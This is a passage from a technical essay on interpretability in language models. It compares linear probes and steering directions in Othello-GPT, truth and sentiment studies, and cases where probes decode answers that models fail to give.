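| 1 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
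| 3 | 72.4% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 71.3% | 77.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 71.1% | 76.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

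c = p · m

No weighted sum of p and m can recover their product, for the same reason that no linear probe could detect agreement from the number of a subject and a verb. If the network stores m along some direction, a high value means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe trained on all moves can't read color from that direction.

Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was nearly perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on the others once its output was reversed. He suspects that the nonlinear probes recovered colour by reading m and p separately and combining them.

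Nanda and colleagues also used the new directions to edit the board. They simply added a multiple of a probe's direction w to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αw

| Edit | No intervention | Through the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The edits worked only when they covered enough layers. The researchers suggest that the network may otherwise use information left over from earlier layers or undo the edit.

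### How the wrong labels mislead

When the labels were black and white, linear probes failed and nonlinear probes succeeded. The probes needed the extra complexity to convert the network's variable, whether a disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, into the experimenters' variable, the disc's color. The network didn't need that conversion, because the rule for legal moves depends on which discs belong to the player to move and is the same for both players. Treating the probe as a stand-in for the network's own decoder therefore led to the false conclusion that the rest of the network decodes the board nonlinearly.

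The edits succeeded despite the mistake because p is fixed within a single position, so changing a disc from black to white also changes its owner. The nonlinear probe's gradient presumably pushed the activation along much the same direction that the linear probes later found, which would explain why the two methods had almost the same error rate for changing a disc's owner. A probe can therefore be a good tool for controlling a network even when the researcher is wrong about what the network represents.

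Harding's framework has trouble with this case. Its linearity constraint would exclude the successful black/white probes, leaving no good proxies for colour. Harding allows researchers to relax the constraint, but the edits would then seem to confirm that the network represents colour nonlinearly. The constraint is much more useful as a reason to reconsider which property to probe for than as a reason to reject particular probes.

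The choice of labels also matters when a probe is used to locate information. In the table, a linear probe's accuracy with black and white labels hardly changes with depth and is at most about 7 points higher than in an untrained network. Someone using this probe to map the network could easily conclude that the network never computes the board state, or that no layer represents it much better than another. With the new labels, accuracy rises through the first five layers and then levels off.

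Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how little the black/white result shows. He asked how well one could predict the board without working out any flips, knowing only which player had placed each disc and when. The best such predictor was about 80% accurate. He then scored each probe by how much of the remaining gap it closed:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

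The linear mine/yours probe was 98.6% accurate and recovered 92% of the gap. The linear black/white probe was 74.5% accurate, below the baseline. Adding placement information to the network's activations raised this to 76.7%, no better than a linear probe on placement alone (76.8%). So although the black/white probe did much better than a constant guess, its accuracy gave no evidence that the network had tracked the flips.

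Garg's nonlinear black/white probe was 89.2% accurate and recovered 45% of the gap. He trained it on much less data than the original study used, so these figures probably understate what such a probe can do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a similar test for a learned world model, which is to check whether an equally simple function of the input would do as well. Othello-GPT passes this test easily, but only when the probe is trained with the right labels.

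Researchers might be able to call almost any representation linear if they were free to choose the labels. Nanda and colleagues raise this worry themselves with an example from physics. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a unit that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the square of the distance.

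Linear probes alone can't settle which labels are right. For Othello, the network's components provide independent evidence. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, while others attend only to the opponent's. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each of the 2,048 units in one part of layer 5 with a short set of rules. The rules could include whether squares were "mine", "yours" or "empty", which had just flipped and where the last move was. The rules predicted 913 units well (an R² above 0.7).

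The researchers then switched off units whose rules matched a particular pattern of discs that made a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the researchers could use the rules to find units that mattered for particular patterns, although the small effect suggests that the network has other ways to find legal moves.

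Singh and colleagues also replaced the well-described units in whole layers with the values their rules predicted, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those units instead, its performance dropped sharply.

### What the board probes leave open

Even with the right labels, the decoded board may not be the only thing the network uses. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes got every square right and the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions contained all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, more often towards the end.

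The network may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But edits after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network uses the board directions to make its predictions late in the game, though probably not on their own.

The form of the representation is also uncertain. Ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds these directions from shared parts. It learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label, and converts the activation h into a table of numbers B(h). Its score for a square s having label c is

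score = rₛᵀ B(h) f_c

B is a linear function of h, so this is still a linear probe of the activation, but it has only 58% as many weights as the separate probes. It also reached 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues could reconstruct the separate probes' directions from its weights, almost exactly in the largest version.

Edits with both kinds of probe produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The researchers chose the best edit strength separately for each test case, which makes low error rates easier to achieve. Because both probes work, neither their accuracy nor the success of the edits shows whether the network builds the board from shared parts. The structured probe does reveal regularities that 192 independent directions would hide.

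Other studies have extended the findings to more networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained several larger language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar edited a transformer trained on chess. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability the model gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which look for directions without labels, succeeded 41% of the time.

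Cao, Hindupur and Ba (November 2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fed Othello-GPT three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to enclose any of the opponent's discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and one kind of violation from another. The researchers leave for future work whether changing these activations changes the network's behaviour, so we only know that the violations are decodable.

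Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding about a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Two different openings can lead to the same board, with the same legal moves, yet this version could predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. Its predictions must therefore depend on the order in which the moves were played as well as on the current board.

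## Truth and sentiment: reading a concept and changing it

Nanda and colleagues changed the board represented in Othello-GPT by adding a probe's direction to the activations. Researchers often steer language models in the same way, using the direction of a probe trained to recognise a concept such as truth or sentiment. This also tests the proxy reading, because if the rest of the network decodes the concept as the probe does, the direction that recognises it best should also be very effective at changing it.

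A cruder direction, the average difference between activations with and without the concept, often steers a network better than a direction chosen to recognise the concept. This may count against treating the probe as a stand-in for the network's own decoder, depending on why the two directions differ.

### Filters and patterns

Let μ₁ be the average activation for inputs that have the concept, and μ₀ the average for inputs that lack it. The mean difference is

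Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

It describes how the typical activation changes when the concept is present. It can still be a poor probe, because activations may also vary a lot along this direction for unrelated reasons. The Fisher discriminant, a classical statistical method, corrects for this by choosing the direction w that maximises

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀ Σ_W w)

The top of the fraction is the squared gap between the two groups' average scores. The bottom is the variance of the scores within a group, where Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the activations within groups. The solution is

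w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. In that case, logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds the same direction if it has enough data.

In the two-unit example, unit one holds the label z plus noise and unit two holds the same noise. The average activation is (1, 0) when z is +1 and (−1, 0) when z is −1, so the mean difference is (2, 0) and points along unit one. Within each group the units rise and fall together, so every entry of Σ_W is 1 and the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small multiple λ of the identity matrix I solves this problem:

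w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, which is proportional to (1 + λ, −1)

As λ shrinks towards zero, this becomes (1, −1), the probe that subtracts unit two from unit one. As λ grows, the weight on unit two becomes negligible and the direction approaches the mean difference.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* uses the terms "filter" and "pattern" for this contrast. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. An engineer building a device that responds to brain activity needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, because a filter can put large weights on places where the signal is absent.

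The paper proves that any linear filter has exactly one matching pattern. For a single probe with weights w, it is

a = Σ_h w / Var(w·h)

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the activations. Each entry is the covariance between one unit and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the two-unit example, the subtracting probe's score is z, and only unit one covaries with z, so the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (1, 0).

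In a simulation with 64 measurement channels, a distracting signal partly overlapped the signal of interest. The weights of three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76 before conversion and 0.96 to 0.99 after it. Brain researchers still use the method. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions.

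The pattern of the Fisher discriminant turns out to be the mean difference, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out. If a share π of the inputs have the concept, the overall covariance is

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμᵀ

Multiplying by w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ gives

Σ_h w = [1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ] Δμ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the result points along Δμ. The best linear probe is therefore the concept's filter, and the mean difference is its pattern. The two point in the same direction if the units are uncorrelated within groups and have equal variance, but real activations rarely meet that condition. LEACE measures the label with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

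### Where a push has the most effect

A pattern describes how activations vary with a concept, but not how the rest of the network responds to them. According to the 2014 paper, researchers need a model of how behaviour depends on brain activity to interpret experiments that control that activity directly. Steering is the same kind of experiment, except that it controls a network's activations.

Suppose the downstream system responds to an activation h only through a weighted sum r·h. If w has length 1, a push of length a along w changes this sum by

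r·(h + aw) − r·h = a (r·w) = a ‖r‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and r. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so a push of fixed length has the most effect along r. If the probe's direction were r, no other direction would steer better.

The table applies this to the two-unit example. The last three columns give the effect of a push of fixed length on three downstream systems, as a share of the largest effect possible for that length. A negative number means the push moves the answer the wrong way.

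| Direction | Right, when used as a probe | System reads unit one | System reads unit two | System subtracts unit two from unit one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 84% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| In between, (2, −1) | 98% | 89% | −45% | 95% |
| Subtracting probe, (1, −1) | 100% | 71% | −71% | 100% |

The mean difference steers the system that reads unit one better than the best probe does, but it steers the system that subtracts less well. So if the mean difference steers a real network better than the best probe does, that is some evidence that the network doesn't read the concept as the probe does.

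This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the length of a push depends on how each unit is scaled. Suppose we multiply unit two's values by ten and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by ten. The subtracting probe's weights become (1, −0.1), which is less than 6 degrees from the mean difference. The two directions would now steer almost equally well, although the network's computation has not changed. This kind of rescaling can also change reverse R².

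Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing pushes that have the same side effect instead of the same length. They measure how much each push changes the network's predictions on unrelated text and adjust its strength until the changes are equal. For a small push δ, the side effect is roughly proportional to δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions on unrelated text are to each unit. The direction with the most effect for a given side effect is then F⁻¹r instead of r.

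On the original scale, if predictions on unrelated text are three times as sensitive to unit two as to unit one, the best direction for steering the system that subtracts is (1, −1/9), which is close to the mean difference. When the side effects on unrelated text are equal, steering along the probe's direction is only 63% as effective as steering along the mean difference, even though the probe exactly copies this system's decoder.

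The probe does badly here because its direction also changes the noise. Adding the mean difference to an activation with z = −1 turns (−1 + n, n) into (1 + n, n), which is the activation that z = +1 would have produced with the same noise. Adding (1, −1) is a shorter push that also changes the label to +1, but it lowers n by 1, so a network that uses n for something else will make other mistakes. Harding's control condition is meant to exclude this kind of disturbance, which is a reason to steer with the mean difference even when the probe is a perfect stand-in for the network's own decoder.

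The test is even weaker in a non-linear network, where r varies from input to input and a large push may not have an effect proportional to its length. A probe could closely match the network's decoder over the normal range of activations and still steer badly when researchers push activations beyond that range.

### Truth in LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, an influential early comparison, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how the LLaMA-2 language models represent whether simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", are true. They first used activation patching to find where this information might be. In the 13-billion-parameter model, changing the activations at the end of the statement, including the final punctuation mark, strongly affected whether the model labelled it true or false. They then built their probes from the activations at these positions.

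Mean-difference probes were about as accurate as those trained by logistic regression, including on new kinds of statement, but the mean-difference directions had more influence on the models' outputs. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a case much like the two-unit example, in which logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to reduce interference from an unrelated feature. The mean difference points along truth if the other feature varies independently of truth.

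If another feature correlates with truth in the training data, the mean difference includes that feature too. In true statements about cities, for instance, the city and the country are closely associated. Adding "not" reverses this correlation, since "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but pairs a city with a closely associated country. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for plain statements was roughly opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles some layers later and lined up only in later layers still. A mean difference computed from plain statements in an early layer would therefore mostly reflect association. To reduce this problem, Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on plain and negated statements together.

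Their comparison covers only a few ways of finding a direction. It does not show which direction between the best probe and the mean difference is best for steering, or whether the stronger direction also disturbs the model more.

### Fourteen directions at equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker addressed both issues in November 2026. They tested 14 directions: the mean difference itself and 13 given by the formula for w_λ with different values of λ. They ran the tests on Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

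For truthfulness, the probes classified answers to questions as true or false. The researchers measured steering by how much it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probes classified Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. To test steering, the researchers gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how far steering shifted its next-word prediction from a list of negative words, such as "terrible", towards a list of positive ones. They compared all directions at steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same average amount.

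Since models differ in scale, Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance of a unit within a group. Reading worked best at or near λ = τ, where the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark found a much smaller gap, probably because their statements were designed to differ in little besides truth, which left less unrelated variation for a trained probe to correct for.

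Steering worked best with a direction much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10 and 316 times τ. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the probes and the steering used similar texts.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Steering at λ = τ, original texts | Steering at λ = τ, matched texts |
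|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness, the best probe was a weak steering direction in all three models. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect across the three models. In Llama and Qwen, the best sentiment probe was at λ = 3τ. A direction between the best probe and the mean difference had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

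Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of the sentiment result to a mismatch between the original texts used for probing and for steering. The probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the probe read the steering prompt itself, the direction at λ = τ steered much less well, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma. But the shorter texts also changed the λ of the best probes, to about 32τ in Llama and 3τ in Gemma. The low figures in the last column are for a fixed λ, so the best probes probably steered better.

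The high figure for truthfulness in Gemma is also misleading. The matched version left out an instruction to answer carefully, and without it the effect of the mean difference was only about a third as large as before. The direction at λ = τ looks strong mainly because the mean difference had become weak. The exact percentages therefore depend heavily on the texts, but the order of the best directions is much more stable. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading in all six cases, with either set of texts, and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the experiment at ten depths.

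### Does the split count against the proxy reading?

In the two-unit example, the mean difference could steer better than a perfect copy of the decoder because the side-effect limit penalised the copy. The limit had the opposite effect in these models, where Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the direction at λ = τ as along the mean difference before reaching the same level of side effect.

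The cosine between the two directions was between 0.25 and 0.46. If the proxy reading were right and the models responded only to a weighted sum along the probe's direction, a push of fixed length along the probe would have at least 1/0.46 (about 2.2) times the effect of the same push along the mean difference. Because the push along the probe was also at least 1.3 times as hard, the probe should have steered at least 2.8 times as strongly. In the original experiment, it steered 0.21 to 0.64 times as strongly for truthfulness and 0.76 to 1.00 times as strongly for sentiment. Even the sentiment results, in which the two directions look about equally effective, are far below the prediction.

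Sadeghi and Becker tried the opposite assumption, that only the part of a push along the mean difference has any effect. This predicts a relative effect of

(how hard w_λ can push, relative to Δμ) × cos(w_λ, Δμ)

For each model and concept, the predicted effects of the 14 directions correlated with the measured effects, with correlations from 0.91 to 1.00. For truthfulness, the predicted values were close in Qwen and somewhat too high in Llama at λ = τ. They were too low for sentiment and for Gemma, so other parts of the push must matter there. For truthfulness at least, Llama and Qwen behave more like the system that reads unit one than like the system that subtracts.

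But the truthfulness experiment doesn't test every downstream system that might use truth. The probe was trained on activations at the end of a complete answer, whereas steering changed the probability of the answer's own words. In these models, an activation can't affect earlier words. If part of the network checks whether a finished answer is true, the probe could match it exactly without this experiment showing it. The result is evidence only against the idea that the probe resembles whatever makes the model choose a true answer over a false one.

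The sentiment experiment with matched texts is a better test, because the probe read the same prompt at the position where steering began. The best directions for reading and steering still differed in all three models, but they were closer in Llama than before, where reading worked best at about 32τ and steering at 100τ to 316τ. These results fit a network that reads sentiment along a direction related to the best probe but tilted towards the mean difference.

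Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether directions found in one model work in another. They used unrelated text to fit a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B. A steering direction δ is a change in the activation, so it becomes Mδ. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so they transferred it with the transpose of a second map, from B back to A. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of that model's own steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons.

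This suggests that models resemble each other more in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. The evidence is limited because all 12 comparisons involve the same three models and the maps fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than the unrelated text. AUROC and steering effects are also different kinds of measure, so equal percentages may not mean equal losses. If the tendency is real, a probe that works in several models is not strong evidence that they use the concept in the same way.

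### A truth probe in parts

The comparisons so far treat each direction as a whole. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split one into parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on a given input. The score of a probe with weights w is then approximately

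w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

The model was a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, and its dictionary contained 16,384 features. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether simple factual statements were true. Their probe, taken from earlier work, distinguished true statements from false ones under this instruction with an AUROC of 0.98.

One ranking of the features used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how sensitive that preference is to small changes in the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would produce fewer than one.

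Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activation and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings switched 13% of answers, and removing 54 switched 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the switches weren't caused by a general breakdown.

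The contrast was smaller in a stricter test. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, removing the shared features switched 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features switched 8.5%. The effect peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

Other ablations show more clearly what went wrong with the probe's ranking.

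| What the researchers removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features that line up best with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

To find the 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score, the researchers combined w·dᵢ with how active each feature was, without using any information about the model's answers. Removing these features still switched almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, and nearly three times as many as removing the 16 features that lined up best with the probe. A feature that lines up perfectly with the probe can contribute almost nothing to its score if it is rarely active.

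This is closely related to the difference between filters and patterns, since weights are misleading without information about how the activations vary. The study is good evidence against interpreting a probe by listing the features closest to its direction. It is weaker evidence that this probe reads something the model doesn't use, because removing the probe's direction changed many answers. The gradient ranking, which came from the model's own output, did no better by itself than the probe's ranking.

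The switches also leave some doubt about what the shared features represent. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If about half the statements were true, a model with no information about truth would be right about half the time, however much it favoured one answer. Accuracy moved further from 50%, so the removal probably weakened a tendency to say "True" more than it erased information about which statements were true.

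### Stories that follow a probe

Steering with a probe's direction can work well. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked four language models to write long stories and used another model to mark the main events. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of an event to predict what kind of event would come next. One kind, called social, involved a change in the relationships between characters.

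They steered OLMo-3.1, a model with 32 billion weights, by adding the direction of the social-event probe at every step as it wrote. They measured the strength of the push in standard deviations of ordinary activations along that direction. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, across 100 stories per condition.

| Strength of push | Towards social events | Away from social events |
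|---|---|---|
| 16 standard deviations | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |
| 32 standard deviations | +26.1 points | −32.7 points |

A push of the same strength in a random direction reduced the share of social events, so a general disturbance can't explain the increases. The push away from social events had a larger effect than the random one.

These results are compatible with the weak steering that Sadeghi and Becker found for truth. The formula for a linear system predicts some effect in the intended direction whenever r·w is positive, even if the probe and the network's decoder point in very different directions. In the two-unit example, steering with the subtracting probe has 71% of the best possible effect on the system that reads unit one, and a harder push would produce the full effect. Jung and colleagues used very hard pushes and didn't compare the probe with the mean difference. Their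 experiment shows that the probe's direction overlaps with something that influences the story, but not that it is the best direction or that the model reads upcoming events the way the probe does.

The steering was also imprecise. It changed the shares of the other kinds of event, and the strongest steering towards social events produced 7 stories with no events and 5 that the annotating model flagged as degenerate.

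The same method failed in Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, although its probe predicted social events just as well. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, weak pushes made no clear difference. At 8 standard deviations, the share of social events fell whichever way the researchers pushed, and most stories degenerated; at 16, all of them did. The two models' probes came from different layers, and a different layer or way of applying the push might have worked in Gemma. But the comparison shows that we can't judge how well a probe's direction will steer a model from how well the probe predicts.

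Some properties seem hard to change along any direction researchers have tried. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token (a word or word piece). A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether its eventual answer to a logic problem would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin then tried to raise the model's success rate by pushing its activations along directions from earlier probes of the same model. The directions were chosen in seven ways, such as using a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers. The pushes changed what the model wrote, but none consistently raised its success rate.

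The tests were small, one with only 12 problems, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the failure of the mean difference suggests that using a filter instead of a pattern was not the only problem. Activations can show that the reasoning is likely to go well, for example because the problem is easy or an early step happened to be right, without containing anything researchers could increase to improve the reasoning.

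## Answers a probe can read but the model does not give

Sometimes a probe reads the right answer from a language model's activations while the model answers wrongly. The probe's success shows that the answer is easy to extract, but not that the model computed it and then failed to output it. An answer can be easy to extract for several other reasons.

### Questions about cause and effect

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave nine chat models short stories, each followed by a causal question. They focused on 80 stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each question asking whether A causes B with one asking whether B causes A.

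Their probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the prompt. They trained it on stories that agree with common sense, froze it, and applied it to the others. The model's output layer reads the final activation at the same position, so a single run gives both the probe's reading and the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". Five of the nine models give a fair picture:

| Model | Probe right | Model right | Model answers "Yes" |
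|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 98.8% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 100% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 98.1% | 47.5% | 100% |

The probes were at least 91.9% accurate at two layers fixed in advance, so the gap doesn't come from choosing the layers where they did best. Probes trained on random labels reached only 64% to 69%. But both questions in a pair shared the same random label, so this control tests whether a probe memorises pairs of variables. It can't detect a probe that responds to the order of the variables in the question.

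That matters because Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the question's format. The two accuracies may also come from different sets of questions. The probe's score of 99.4% is impossible on 80 questions but fits 159 out of 160, so the probe was evidently scored on both members of each pair. The model's score fits 80 questions, of which 47.5% have "yes" as the right answer. The probe was probably telling forward questions from reversed ones while the model was answering the benchmark's own questions, and the probe's task may be much easier.

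Ding and Zhang base their argument on a stricter set of questions, which separates direct causation from common causes and correlation. In the Qwen model with 14 billion weights, both the probe and the model were right on all six types of question, so these questions support the probe but don't show a gap between what it can read and what the model answers. When they left two closely matched types out of the probe's training, the probe got only 8% of one of them right, while the model still got them all right. If the probe resembled the decoder behind those correct answers, it should not have failed so badly.

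### Interventions on the causal direction

To test whether the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses the information, Ding and Zhang took the difference between the activations for each question and its reverse, and found the main direction of these differences. This direction is closer to a mean difference than to the trained probe's weights. They projected it out of the activations and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predictions still differed between the two questions.

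| What they removed | Change in the divergence |
|---|---|
| Main direction from commonsense stories | −96.3% |
| Main direction from stories with made-up words | −31.7% |
| Whatever predicts the label linearly (LEACE) | −21.6% |
| A random direction | +0.7% |

The 96% drop is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because the researchers made this change after the last layer, where only the output step remains. Removing the main difference between two activations there will make the outputs similar, whatever that difference represents. LEACE removed the linearly readable label but left most of the divergence, which suggests that much of the divergence came from something else.

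They also moved each activation along the direction to the average position for commonsense stories. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 51.2%, and moving the activations further did no better. We can conclude little from this null result, because the two groups of stories differ by only about half a standard deviation along the direction, and moving an activation to a position more typical of commonsense stories is not the same as changing the answer it encodes.

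Finally, they took 42 questions the model got wrong and replaced the whole final activation with one from a commonsense question it got right. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57%), compared with 13 for a random replacement. But a full replacement after the last layer simply makes the model give the other question's answer. With two possible answers, that will often be right by luck, and the 95% interval (43% to 71%) includes 50%.

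Changing the question gives better evidence that the model has the information. The same model was right 26% of the time when asked outright whether A caused B, but 99% of the time when asked to choose between "A → B" and "B → A". The right arrow was always listed as option A, but a preference for that letter can't fully explain the result, because the model scored below 40% when option A was "Yes, A causes B". Still, choosing an arrow is a different task, because someone can know that smoking affects cancer in a story without having worked out whether smoking causes or prevents it.

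### Valid and invalid arguments

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), in *When Decodability Is Not Enough*, looked for a similar gap in logical reasoning. They gave five open-weight models premises and a claim, and tested whether the models could tell if the claim followed from the premises. Each valid example had a matched invalid one, and the pairs varied in type of inference, subject matter, wording and difficulty.

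The models did little better than chance at judging validity, but probes could often read it from their activations almost perfectly. The probes also worked well on wordings, subjects and types of inference left out of their training. But exhaustive tests, each leaving something out, found clear limits to this generalisation.

Validity was also highly decodable on the examples the models got wrong, wherever that comparison was well defined. It is not well defined, for example, when a model calls every argument valid, because all its errors are then on invalid arguments and a probe has no valid ones to distinguish them from.

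When Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava pushed the activations along the probes' directions, the effects were weak and no more specific than those of random directions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic. A probe could read whether a digit had to be carried, but moving the activation to the other value didn't make the model prefer the corresponding answer. The paper notes that changing one position at one layer can't show that the carry is irrelevant to the answer.

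Not all models judge validity poorly. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models were correct 81% to 91% of the time without writing out their reasoning, and more often with it. The task was different, but models like these would be useful for comparison because researchers could check whether their correct answers depend on the direction a probe finds.

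### How the probe can be right when the model is wrong

The model may have worked out the answer and failed to express it. This doesn't require the information to disappear before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1, let the final activation hold Z, and let the model score the two answers as

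score for 0 = 0, score for 1 = Z − 2

The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activation is right every time, including when the model is wrong. But anyone could also recover Z from the second score, so the information reaches the output scores and the error occurs only in the final choice.

Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore propose comparing a probe on the final activation with a probe on the model's scores. They tried this on a Pythia model that had to recall which of six tasks went with a name. On the model's errors, the two probes' losses were nearly identical. The test had little power, though, because both probes were right only 14% to 18% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the six tasks.

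Ding and Zhang's results may be an example of the same problem. When they tried to recalibrate the Qwen model's answers, its "Yes" and "No" scores separated the calibration questions perfectly, but at a threshold far from the one that decides the answer. They treat this as an artefact of the fitting method. It may also mean that the label could be read from the model's scores, but a bias towards one answer kept it from showing in the model's answers.

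Another explanation is that the probe computes the answer from values the model never combines. Suppose a model reads two numbers, x and y, and stores them in separate units. A linear probe can learn the weights (1, −1) and classify whether x is larger, even if nothing in the model compares them.

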